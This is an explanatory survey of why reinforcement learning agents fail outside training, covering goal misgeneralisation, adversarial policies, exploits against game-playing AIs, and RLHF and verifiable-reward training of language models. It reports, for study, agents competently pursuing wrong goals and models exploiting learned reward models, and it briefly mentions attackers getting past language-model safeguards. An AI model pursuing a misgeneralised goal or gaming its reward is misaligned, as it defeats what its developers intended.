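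This is a shortcut, a clue that goes along with reward in training but is not part of the task. It does no harm in the normal game, so it does not show up in the score, and more practice against the same opponent only reinforces it.

An agent may do worse on an altered game because the new version is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), from the same group, avoids this problem by making Atari games easier. People maintained their performance on the simplified versions, but agents trained with several methods did much worse. The changes make the games easier for people, but an agent that infers the ball's position from the other paddle loses useful information when that paddle disappears. That agent is still brittle in the sense used here, because the ball is in full view and a competent person would watch it.

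### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, which also gives agents a misleading clue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the normal game, then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

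The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it trained on. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent's reward in the new environment has to be low, and on average its behaviour has to satisfy

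p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here τ is a record of the states and actions in one episode. The left side is the probability of that record if the system were trying to maximise some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is its probability if the system were following some policy without regard to any goal, averaged over many possible policies. These probabilities are hard to calculate, and the researchers calculated them only in a small grid world. In the larger games, they inferred the goal from the agents' behaviour.

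"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause much worse outcomes.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication with 100,000 training levels. When the coin was moved, a standard agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because a character running to the right will often touch it on the way. A baseline agent, used to check for this, collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. The small difference could be because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also reports that the standard agent ran straight past coins it had missed.

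The reward in CoinRun was correct, since it came only from the coin. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore a different problem from a wrongly specified reward. The 100,000 training levels varied in almost every other way, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that had learned only to "go right" would still get the coin.

In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always placed a piece of cheese in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

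Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. This is a weaker example of brittleness, because nothing in training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered, and a person with the same experience might also choose the gem. The coin is a clearer case, though even there it helps people to know that coins in video games are usually worth collecting.

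### When the best training policy is the wrong one

Some of these failures happen because the agent can only guess the values of states it has not visited. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, identified another cause that would remain even if those guesses were as good as the training data allowed. A policy can be the best possible for every training level and still be a bad choice for new levels, because it ignores what the agent has not learned.

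One example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. With enough practice, it can learn to read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so following the map works better there. If it can read only 80% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows in a new zoo, but training has taught it to follow the map.

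The same problem appears in a guessing game where an agent has to name a picture and loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer. Suppose that after training, the agent has two possible labels for a new picture, one 60% likely to be right and the other 40%. If it guesses the likelier label every time, it will be right on the first guess in 60% of cases and never right in the other 40%.

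Now suppose the agent has no memory of its earlier guesses but can choose at random. If it picks the likelier label with probability q, the average number of tries is:

0.6 / q + 0.4 / (1 − q)

The average number of tries is 40.6 when q is 0.99 and 4.67 when q is 0.9. The best choice is to pick each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, which makes q about 0.55 and the average about 1.98. An agent with a memory can do better by guessing the likelier label first and the other one second, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 tries.

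An agent with only one guess, as in ordinary image classification, should always choose the more likely label. The problem therefore comes from having to act repeatedly, so Ghosh and colleagues conclude that generalisation in reinforcement learning has a difficulty that supervised learning lacks.

They tested this by training DQN on 10,000 pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. In training, it could learn the right label for each picture, so it had no reason to learn what to do after a mistake. When it misjudged a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer at every step. A version that ruled out each wrong label after trying it did just as well on the training pictures and much better on new ones.

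To describe the general problem, they imagine all the worlds that fit what the agent saw in training. Every new episode takes place in one of these worlds, but the agent doesn't know which. If the worlds have the right probabilities, an agent's average return across them equals its expected return on new levels. Even if the agent can see the whole screen, its environment is effectively partially observable, because it can't see which world it is in. To act well, it generally needs a memory, so that it can use what has happened in the episode to narrow down which world that is.

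The best policy under this uncertainty can even avoid every action that would be best if the agent knew the truth. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, A and B, and two buttons. The first button earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, and the second does the reverse. Doing nothing earns 0. In either world, one of the buttons is the best choice. But an agent with no memory loses half a point on average whichever button it presses, so it should do nothing.

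The same reasoning applies to the moved coin. The training levels are consistent with a reward for collecting the coin or a reward for reaching the right-hand end. A cautious policy would collect the coin on the way to the end and earn nearly the full reward in either case. Nothing in training pushed PPO toward such a policy, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Ghosh and colleagues turned the theory into a training method called LEEP. It trains four policies with PPO, each on a different random sample of the training levels, and penalises each one for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives an action a substantial probability if any of the four policies does. In tests on four Procgen games with 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in three games and about equally well in the fourth.

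The most striking result came from mazes with only 50 training levels, where PPO's score on new mazes fell during training below that of the random policy it had started with. LEEP avoided this decline. It is still a crude approximation, because four policies cannot represent all the worlds that fit the training data, and the researchers think it may be hard to scale up.

### Making training more varied

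The most direct remedy is to vary the training levels more, and a small amount of the right variety can be very effective. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the CoinRun agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept using location as a clue until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area around the top right corner.

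Random actions can also add variety to training. In Amidar, Witty and colleagues had an agent begin each training episode with up to 50 random actions, which nearly doubled its reward in the altered games. Training for longer slightly reduced performance in those games. In CoinRun with 500 training levels, adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than several standard techniques from supervised learning, such as covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Combining those techniques helped only slightly more than using the best one alone, so they may all address the same weakness.

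Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary algorithms generalised better than more complicated ones designed to generalise. Larger networks, however, did improve generalisation on both CoinRun and Procgen.

In domain randomisation, robotics researchers train an agent in a simulator and randomly vary properties such as friction and surface texture, in the hope that the real world will be another variation. The best-known example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2019 to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Training began with a single simulated setting, and the training program widened the range of each property, such as the size of the cube, whenever the agent was doing well. The real hand kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which had occurred in the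 simulator.

The hand's network was recurrent, meaning it had a memory, so it could adjust to the properties of the cube it was holding. Ghosh and colleagues cite the hand as an example of recurrent networks improving generalisation, which fits their theory. But in ten trials at each difficulty, the hand completed only about 60% of the medium scrambles and 20% of the hardest. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the agent only had to learn to handle the cube.

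Domain randomisation also depends on people to decide what to vary. A simulator's developers may include many kinds of friction but leave out a loose screw. Widening every range doesn't fully solve this, because an agent with limited network capacity and training time may end up doing everything only moderately well.

### Letting a program choose the levels

Random variation also wastes much of the training on levels that are too easy or impossible. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis on choosing training levels automatically, notes that even leading methods such as PPO had significant gaps between training and test scores in all 16 Procgen games.

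Many programs that choose training levels look for high regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. Suppose an agent solves an easy maze 98% of the time, a harder one 30% of the time, and a maze with no way out 0% of the time. The best possible rates are 100%, 100% and 0%, so the regrets are 2, 70 and 0 percentage points. The program will choose the harder maze, where the agent has the most to learn. If it looked for the lowest score instead, it would soon settle on impossible levels like the third maze.

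The best possible score on a level is usually unknown. PAIRED, introduced by Michael Dennis and colleagues in 2020, estimates it by training a second agent on the same levels. A third network designs the levels and earns reward when the second agent does better than the first. The estimate depends on how well the second agent performs. If both agents have the same weakness, the measured regret, which is the gap between their scores, will be zero on levels that expose it, and the designer will earn no reward for building them.

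Regret can also help with goal misgeneralisation. If only one level in 10,000 has its coin in an unusual place, an agent that ignores the coin loses almost no reward on average, but its regret on that level is high. A program that selects levels with high regret will use that level more often once it finds it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested this in small grid worlds and found that regret-based methods were more robust than random sampling, though they did not prevent the problem in every case.

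The program can only choose among levels that its generator can produce. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that runs right incurs no regret by ignoring the coin. Before the program could choose levels with the coin elsewhere, a person would have to think of letting the generator vary its position.

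## Opponents that win by behaving strangely (from 2019)

An opponent in a game usually can't edit what an agent sees, but it can choose where to stand and how to move. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether that is enough to defeat agents that had become strong through self-play. Some of their attackers won most of their games while lying on the ground. In the same year, human players found ways to beat OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. Both results suggest that self-play can leave an agent with weaknesses.

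### Treating the victim as part of the environment

In self-play, both agents keep learning, so each faces an opponent whose behavior changes. If one agent stops learning, the other can treat it as a fixed part of the environment, like gravity. Researchers call the fixed agent the victim. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make the victim fail.

Suppose a goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time and otherwise right, and a shot scores whenever the goalkeeper dives the other way. An attacker who always shoots right will score 70% of the time, without needing to know why the goalkeeper prefers the left.

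In general, the next state s′ depends on the attacker's action a and the victim's action b. Averaging over the victim's choices gives a transition rule that depends only on the attacker's action:

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here π(b | s) is the probability that the victim picks action b in state s, and T is the game's own transition rule. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the attacker can use a standard algorithm such as PPO.

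The attacker does not need the parameters of the victim's network, but it has to play many games against the victim, and the victim has to stay the same. Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed victim is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a system and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

### Winning without standing up

The victims came from a 2018 project by Trapit Bansal and colleagues, who had trained simulated robots to compete with each other. Each robot observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four games:

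- You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line;
- Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout between two humanoids;
- Sumo Humans, in which a humanoid wins by staying on its feet after its opponent has fallen;
- Sumo Ants, the same contest between four-legged robots.

The victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps against older versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

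In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker and won 86% of episodes without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The normal blocker, which had learned by self-play to stand in the way, won only 47%. A person could easily run past someone lying on the floor, so the runner is brittle in the sense used here.

The attacker in Kick and Defend did not stand up either. In Sumo Humans, where falling means losing, it knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did.

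To check whether any odd behaviour would confuse the victims, the researchers tried one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the Sumo games, so the attackers must have found something more specific. In Kick and Defend, they won 30% to 50% of games. A goalkeeper that does nothing still wins whenever the kicker misses, so the attack was less remarkable there.

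### The runner that did better blind

The attacking blocker could have been winning by getting in the runner's way. Gleave and colleagues tested this by hiding the blocker from the runner, so that the runner always saw it in the same typical starting position. The table shows the percentage of games the blocker won.

| | Normal blocker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that sees the blocker | 47 | 86 |
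| Runner that does not | 78 | 1 |

The blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, so the attack depended on what the runner saw. The runner did need its sight against the normal blocker. More information should never hurt an ideal reasoner, which could always ignore it, but this runner had learned to react to the blocker's body and kept reacting even when this was harmful.

Which blocker is better also depends on the runner. The attacker is much better than the other blocker against the runner that can see, but almost useless against the one that can't. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because blocking a runner looks like a game of skill in which the better player wins more often.

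The researchers then recorded the activations in each victim's network, which are the numbers it computes between its input and its output, while the victim played a normal opponent. They fitted a statistical model to these activations and used it to measure how unusual the victim's activations were against other opponents. The attackers produced the most unusual activations, but the random opponent produced activations that were nearly as unusual. Since the random opponent almost never won You Shall Not Pass, unusual activations alone can't explain the attackers' wins. The attackers had to find unfamiliar observations that also led the victim to take bad actions.

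Attackers also seemed to do better when they could influence more of the victim's input numbers. In Sumo Humans, 24 of these numbers describe the opponent's joints, compared with 15 in Sumo Ants, where the attackers did much worse. This fits the earlier finding that an attack on an image becomes stronger when it can change more pixels. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over than a two-legged one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of input size.

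### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the attacker. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents taught the runner to handle the attacker and made it forget less, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from just under half.

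Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new attackers against them. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner.

The new attackers lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the original had made it fall without touching it. This is encouraging because it suggests that retraining removed the simplest way of confusing the runner. The researchers thought that many more rounds of retraining might protect against a wide range of attackers, but they did not test this.

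### How people beat OpenAI Five

Human players can't play 20 million steps against an agent, but they can share what they learn. OpenAI saw this in 2017 with an earlier bot that played Dota 2 one against one. The bot beat several top professionals, and one of them called it unbeatable. At a tournament, OpenAI then let visitors try to beat it by any means they liked. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three methods that worked in over 1,000 games:

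- leading the small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, on a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell;
- buying two items that made the player faster than the bot at the start, then using the early lead to kill it twice;
- landing several spells in quick succession at the start, which took a lot of skill.

A professional had already beaten the bot by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. The bot had never faced this in training. After the loss exposed the weakness, OpenAI fixed it by adding the purchase to the training games.

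OpenAI Five, a later program that played as a team of five, lost two matches at a major tournament in 2018. The Wire noted that its heroes seemed reluctant to split up, although the map is large and teams often need to be in several places at once. In April 2019, after much more training, it beat the world champions, OG. OG chose an unusual line-up in the first game to target its supposed weaknesses, but WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OpenAI Five kept winning the team fights.

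OpenAI (2019) announced the public matches later that month as a test of how exploitable the program was. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, humans needed 459 games to get their first win.

Some reports of OpenAI Five's final record are misleading. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* states that 42 teams beat the program, but 42 is the number of games it lost. Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams out of 3,193 that played. GamesBeat gives only 4,075 wins, which is the total without the abandoned games.

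One team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of all the human wins. At the average human win rate of about 0.6% a game, a streak that long would practically never happen, so this team had almost certainly found a strategy that worked. OpenAI Five did not learn during the event, so the same strategy could keep working.

According to ONE Esports, a gaming news site, the team avoided large fights and spread out to attack buildings along different paths. It killed enemy creeps before they reached its base, which kept the base's defences active, and used invisibility to escape. OpenAI Five was slow to protect its main building, so the team bought items that damage buildings and quickly destroyed the main building. This is the only detailed account of the tactics, but it fits Berner and colleagues' description of the program's style, which relied heavily on large group battles. Copies with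 the same style would probably not have given one another much practice against opponents who refused to fight.

Some of OpenAI Five's weaknesses came from its hand-written scripts rather than from self-play, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that more training would not fix those. He thought the program could still learn to handle invisibility. He also pointed out that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that works on ordinary game bots. That is a fair point, since more than 99% of teams never won. But the players had only four days, and the experiments with simulated robots suggest that a trained attacker might have found more weaknesses.

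### MaNa's win against AlphaStar

AlphaStar's early defeat is harder to interpret. Five of its ten wins in December 2018 were against the StarCraft II professional TLO, who was not playing his usual race, and the other five were against MaNa, a higher-ranked player. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) notes that AlphaStar used a completely different strategy in each of TLO's games, which made it hard for him to learn from one game to the next.

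AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains that the version MaNa beat the following month had a more restricted view of the map. DeepMind rated this version almost as strong as the earlier one, based on matches between agents, but had not tested it against a professional before that match.

Many viewers credited MaNa's win to his repeated raids on AlphaStar's base, because the program kept responding to them in the same way. He had also scouted carefully and built an army suited to beating AlphaStar's. A commenter in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a forum discussion of the matches, reports that MaNa said the raids did not win him the game. The win is much weaker evidence than the ten-game streak in Dota 2, because it was a single game against a new version of AlphaStar and the explanation is disputed.

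### Measuring exploitability

A match shows how an agent does against one opponent. Exploitability measures how it does against the worst opponent possible:

exploitability = v* − v(π, best response)

Here v* is the average result that perfect play guarantees, and v(π, best response) is policy π's average result against the opponent that does best against it. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, v* is 0.

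If a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent that always plays paper wins 50% of games and loses 20%, so it gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game on average. Always playing rock would lose 0.1 per game, and always playing scissors would lose 0.2. Paper is therefore the best response, and the policy's exploitability is 0.3. A policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

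But an unexploitable policy can be a poor test of other policies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that picks each move a third of the time will break even on average against a player that always picks rock, even though anyone could beat the second player by always playing paper.

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues found a similar problem in Leduc, the small poker game described earlier. An agent they trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, lost 0.72 a game to a nearly unexploitable opponent. The best possible opponent would have won about 2.39 a game against it, slightly more than against an agent that plays at random.

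Exploitability is less informative in games like chess. A strong player with one losing line of play and a player that always resigns are equally exploitable, because the best opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to learn to beat an agent.

### Searching for the best response

Calculating exploitability exactly requires examining the whole game, which takes 30 millionths of a second in Leduc but is impossible in Go. Timbers and colleagues instead fixed the victim and trained an attacker against it with a method based on AlphaZero. During its search, the attacker could use the victim's policy to predict the victim's replies.

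The result is called an approximate best response. The best possible opponent must do at least as well as the attacker, so the attacker's winnings are a lower bound on what that opponent could win. Against the A2C agent in Leduc, the attacker won about 2.23 a game, 93% of what the best possible opponent would win.

They also trained their own version of AlphaZero to play Go. The attacker learned to beat it however many visits it used, although more visits made the weakness take longer to find. The attack relied on how the game was scored at the end. Human players remove stones that are certain to be captured before counting the score, but the computer's rules left them on the board. The attacker led the game to a nearly full board where both sides passed, and the victim's network predicted a certain win when the victim had lost. The victim would have won by human scoring, but a competent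 person who knew the computer's rule would have captured those stones before passing.

In chess, the attacker beat an early version of the victim but failed after the victim had trained for longer. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game by chance, so it had no reward to learn from. Better opponents almost certainly existed, because the victim could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. A failed attack may therefore show only that the search was poor, even when the agent has a weakness.

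### Why self-play goes round in circles

Fictitious play solves the problem of the rock-paper-scissors cycles described earlier by training each new strategy against the average of all the previous ones. The moves still cycle, but each move's overall share approaches one third. Mathematicians have proved that the average strategy approaches unexploitable play in every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

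The proof assumes that each new strategy is the best possible response. In a large game, training finds only a reasonably good response, usually by changing the current network a little at a time. Two agents can therefore reach a point where neither gains from any small change, even though a very different policy would beat one of them. Gleave and colleagues think their attack can succeed then because the attacker starts with random parameters, probably far from the policies that self-play has explored.

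Keeping the average is also difficult. Developers usually train one network against a sample of past opponents, and when it learns to beat a new opponent it may forget how to beat an old one, as the retrained runner did. *ApproxED* (2023) trains agents to reduce an estimate of their exploitability directly, because earlier methods for finding unexploitable strategies usually cycled or diverged.

### Do cycles shrink as skill rises?

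If most cycles involve weak players, agents trained by self-play could escape the cycles as they improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy have this structure. It pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everyone.

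They proved that the middle can be enormous. Two players could use their opening moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following. They would then look up who should win in an agreed list, and the other player would lose on purpose. The list can contain any pattern of wins, including a cycle through every strategy. Go allows each player to send at least 1,000 bits before the result is settled, so it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play these strategies, but they show how many strategies training could cycle through without improving.

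The claim that the top narrows rests on experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents for each of several games, varying the agents' search depth and random seed. They worked out which agents a perfect player would mix, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. The removed groups were largest at medium skill and smaller towards the top. In Blotto, a game that theorists use but few people play, the groups kept growing as skill increased.

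The researchers also tested how many opponents an agent needs to train against. They started with a population of weak agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest agent with a new one that beat the population on average. Small populations went in cycles, but nearly all populations above a certain size, which depended on the game, reached the strongest agent.

These experiments support the hypothesis for the agents sampled, but those agents cover only a tiny fraction of the strategies possible in any real game. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies. The sample for the board games also contained no agents trained to exploit a particular victim, so it could have missed opponents like the blocker that never stands up. The blocker's success could mean that cycles persist at high skill, or that the runner was further from the highest level of skill than its results suggested. Czarnecki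 and colleagues mention the human wins over OpenAI Five, and argue that such cycles may affect learning algorithms much more than people.

### Leagues and growing populations

AlphaStar's final version trained in a league designed to find these weaknesses. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later study of the method, the league had a main agent for each of the game's three races, and each main agent had one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

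The main agents played themselves and past members of the league, and more often faced opponents that gave them trouble. Main exploiters played only the current main agents, so they did not have to be good against any other opponent. League exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league. The developers regularly reset the exploiters to make them look for new strategies, and saved copies of the old exploiters as opponents.

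Czarnecki and colleagues give a partial justification for this approach. If a population contains every strategy in one of their groups, then any new strategy that beats the whole population must belong to a stronger group. But developers have no practical way to check that a population contains every strategy in a group. A league therefore makes training more likely to find a weakness, but it puts no limit on how exploitable the main agent remains.

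Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, offers a firmer guarantee under ideal conditions. It keeps a population of policies and a table of their results against each other. It calculates the best mixture of these policies, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds the new policy to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the population starts with only rock. The best response is paper, so PSRO adds paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is paper alone, so PSRO adds scissors next. With all three in the population, the best mixture plays each a third of the time. This mixture is unexploitable, meaning that no new policy can beat it.

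The same is true of any finite game if every response is exact, but the population may have to become extremely large first. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate responses. If training finds no policy that beats the mixture, PSRO will stop even if one exists, just as the attack on the chess agent failed.

DeepNash, which DeepMind built for Stratego in 2022, trains without a population. It changes the reward to penalize a policy for moving away from a reference policy. This damps the swings between strategies, and training settles on a policy that becomes the next reference. In theory, repeating these steps leads to unexploitable play. But the proof doesn't cover a large neural network that learns from a sample of games, and nobody can calculate DeepNash's exploitability in the full game. Its strong results against expert human players are good evidence of skill, but they don't show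 that it is unexploitable.

### Searching for situations instead of opponents

An agent's developers can also look for game situations it handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this for TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. Its method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball and keeps a set of other football policies for comparison.

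MADRID repeatedly takes a stored situation, changes it slightly, and estimates TiZero's regret, which here means how much better a comparison policy would do from the same position. For each cell and each comparison policy, it keeps the situation with the highest regret it has found. Together, these situations map TiZero's weaknesses across the pitch, including some that involve the offside rule.

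The comparison helps to separate brittleness from bad luck, because the other policies would probably also concede a goal from a hopeless position. Like PAIRED, though, MADRID misses any weakness shared by the agents it compares. Developers can use it to find concrete failures to study, but they can't be sure that they have found them all.

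## Language models trained by reward and the inputs that mislead them (2017 to 2026)

Most agents that play games or control robots start with random parameters, but a language model starts reward training with a great deal of knowledge, because it has already learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Rewards based on human judgements turned such models into useful assistants in 2022, and rewards from automatic checks have since made them very good at competition mathematics and programming. But adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem can still make a trained model get it wrong, and determined attackers have got past most of the published safeguards they have studied closely.

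### Writing as a sequence of actions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process has the form of a reinforcement learning problem in which the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. The reward usually arrives only when the reply is finished. If the model can run programs or search the web, the results also become part of the text.

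A network with random parameters would almost never earn a reward this way, because with 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Pretraining, the earlier stage of learning from text, removes most of this difficulty. A model trained on many worked solutions will often write a correct one, which rewards can then reinforce. If the model never solves a particular problem, there is no success to reinforce, and much of the argument about what rewards teach concerns this limit.

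### Learning from human preferences

Some behaviour is easy to judge but hard to score with a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by having people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict which clip a person would choose:

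P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R is the total reward the model assigns to a clip. If R is 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model more. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because people sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is obvious.

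The agent trained on the reward model's output while people kept comparing new clips of its behaviour. Contractors typically took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison and spent between half an hour and five hours on each task. They saw less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons.

OpenAI applied the same idea to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the result InstructGPT and describe three steps:

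1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from the models. A ranking of four replies gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model learned from these pairs with the loss described above.
3. The model from step 1 wrote replies to 31,000 more prompts, and PPO adjusted it to raise the reward model's score.

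The third step includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that step 1 produced. For a reply y to a prompt x, training maximises the average of:

R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π is 100 times as likely as π₀ to write a reply, the logarithm is 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.46 from that reply's reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those that people compared, and a model that moves too far from π₀ can get high scores for bad replies.

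With this penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A reply that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, whatever its reward. Suppose a good reply starts with a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, while all other replies earn 0. The good reply's probability rises to about 36% with β at 0.25, and to more than 99% with β at 0.1.

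Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to those of the largest original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the model to imitate good replies accounted for part of the improvement, and training it by reward added more. InstructGPT could also follow instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although both were rare in its training.

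It still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question. The reward was also noisy, since two contractors who ranked the same replies agreed only about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted their choices correctly about as often.

### Rewards that a program can check

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's final answer without a human judge. A program can also check the model's code by running it on a set of tests. Researchers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1 brought this kind of training to wide attention in 2024, but the company published few details. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a much fuller account of how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a similar model.

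DeepSeek's first R1 model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reward training without imitating human solutions. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for marking its reasoning off from the answer. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained learns to exploit them.

R1-Zero learned by group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in this case, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

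A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group has 2 correct answers that earn a reward of 1 and 6 wrong ones that earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the 8 answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

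GRPO then updates the model with the same kind of clipping as PPO and a penalty for drifting from an earlier version. The group's average replaces a value function, which for a language model would usually be a second network of similar size. But every token in an answer shares one advantage, so training also reinforces any mistakes in a correct solution.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it answered each problem 16 times and submitted the most common answer, it reached 86.7%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown examples of either. But its answers were often hard to read and mixed English and Chinese.

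To fix this, DeepSeek trained the final model, R1, by alternating between imitation and reward training. The table shows some results after each stage. AIME and the Chinese olympiad are mathematics competitions, and the last two rows measure how well the model follows instructions and how often a judge prefers its replies.

| Test | R1-Zero | Imitation | Reward for reasoning | More imitation | Mixed rewards (R1) |
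|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad, % | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval), % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Preferred replies (AlpacaEval 2.0), % | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

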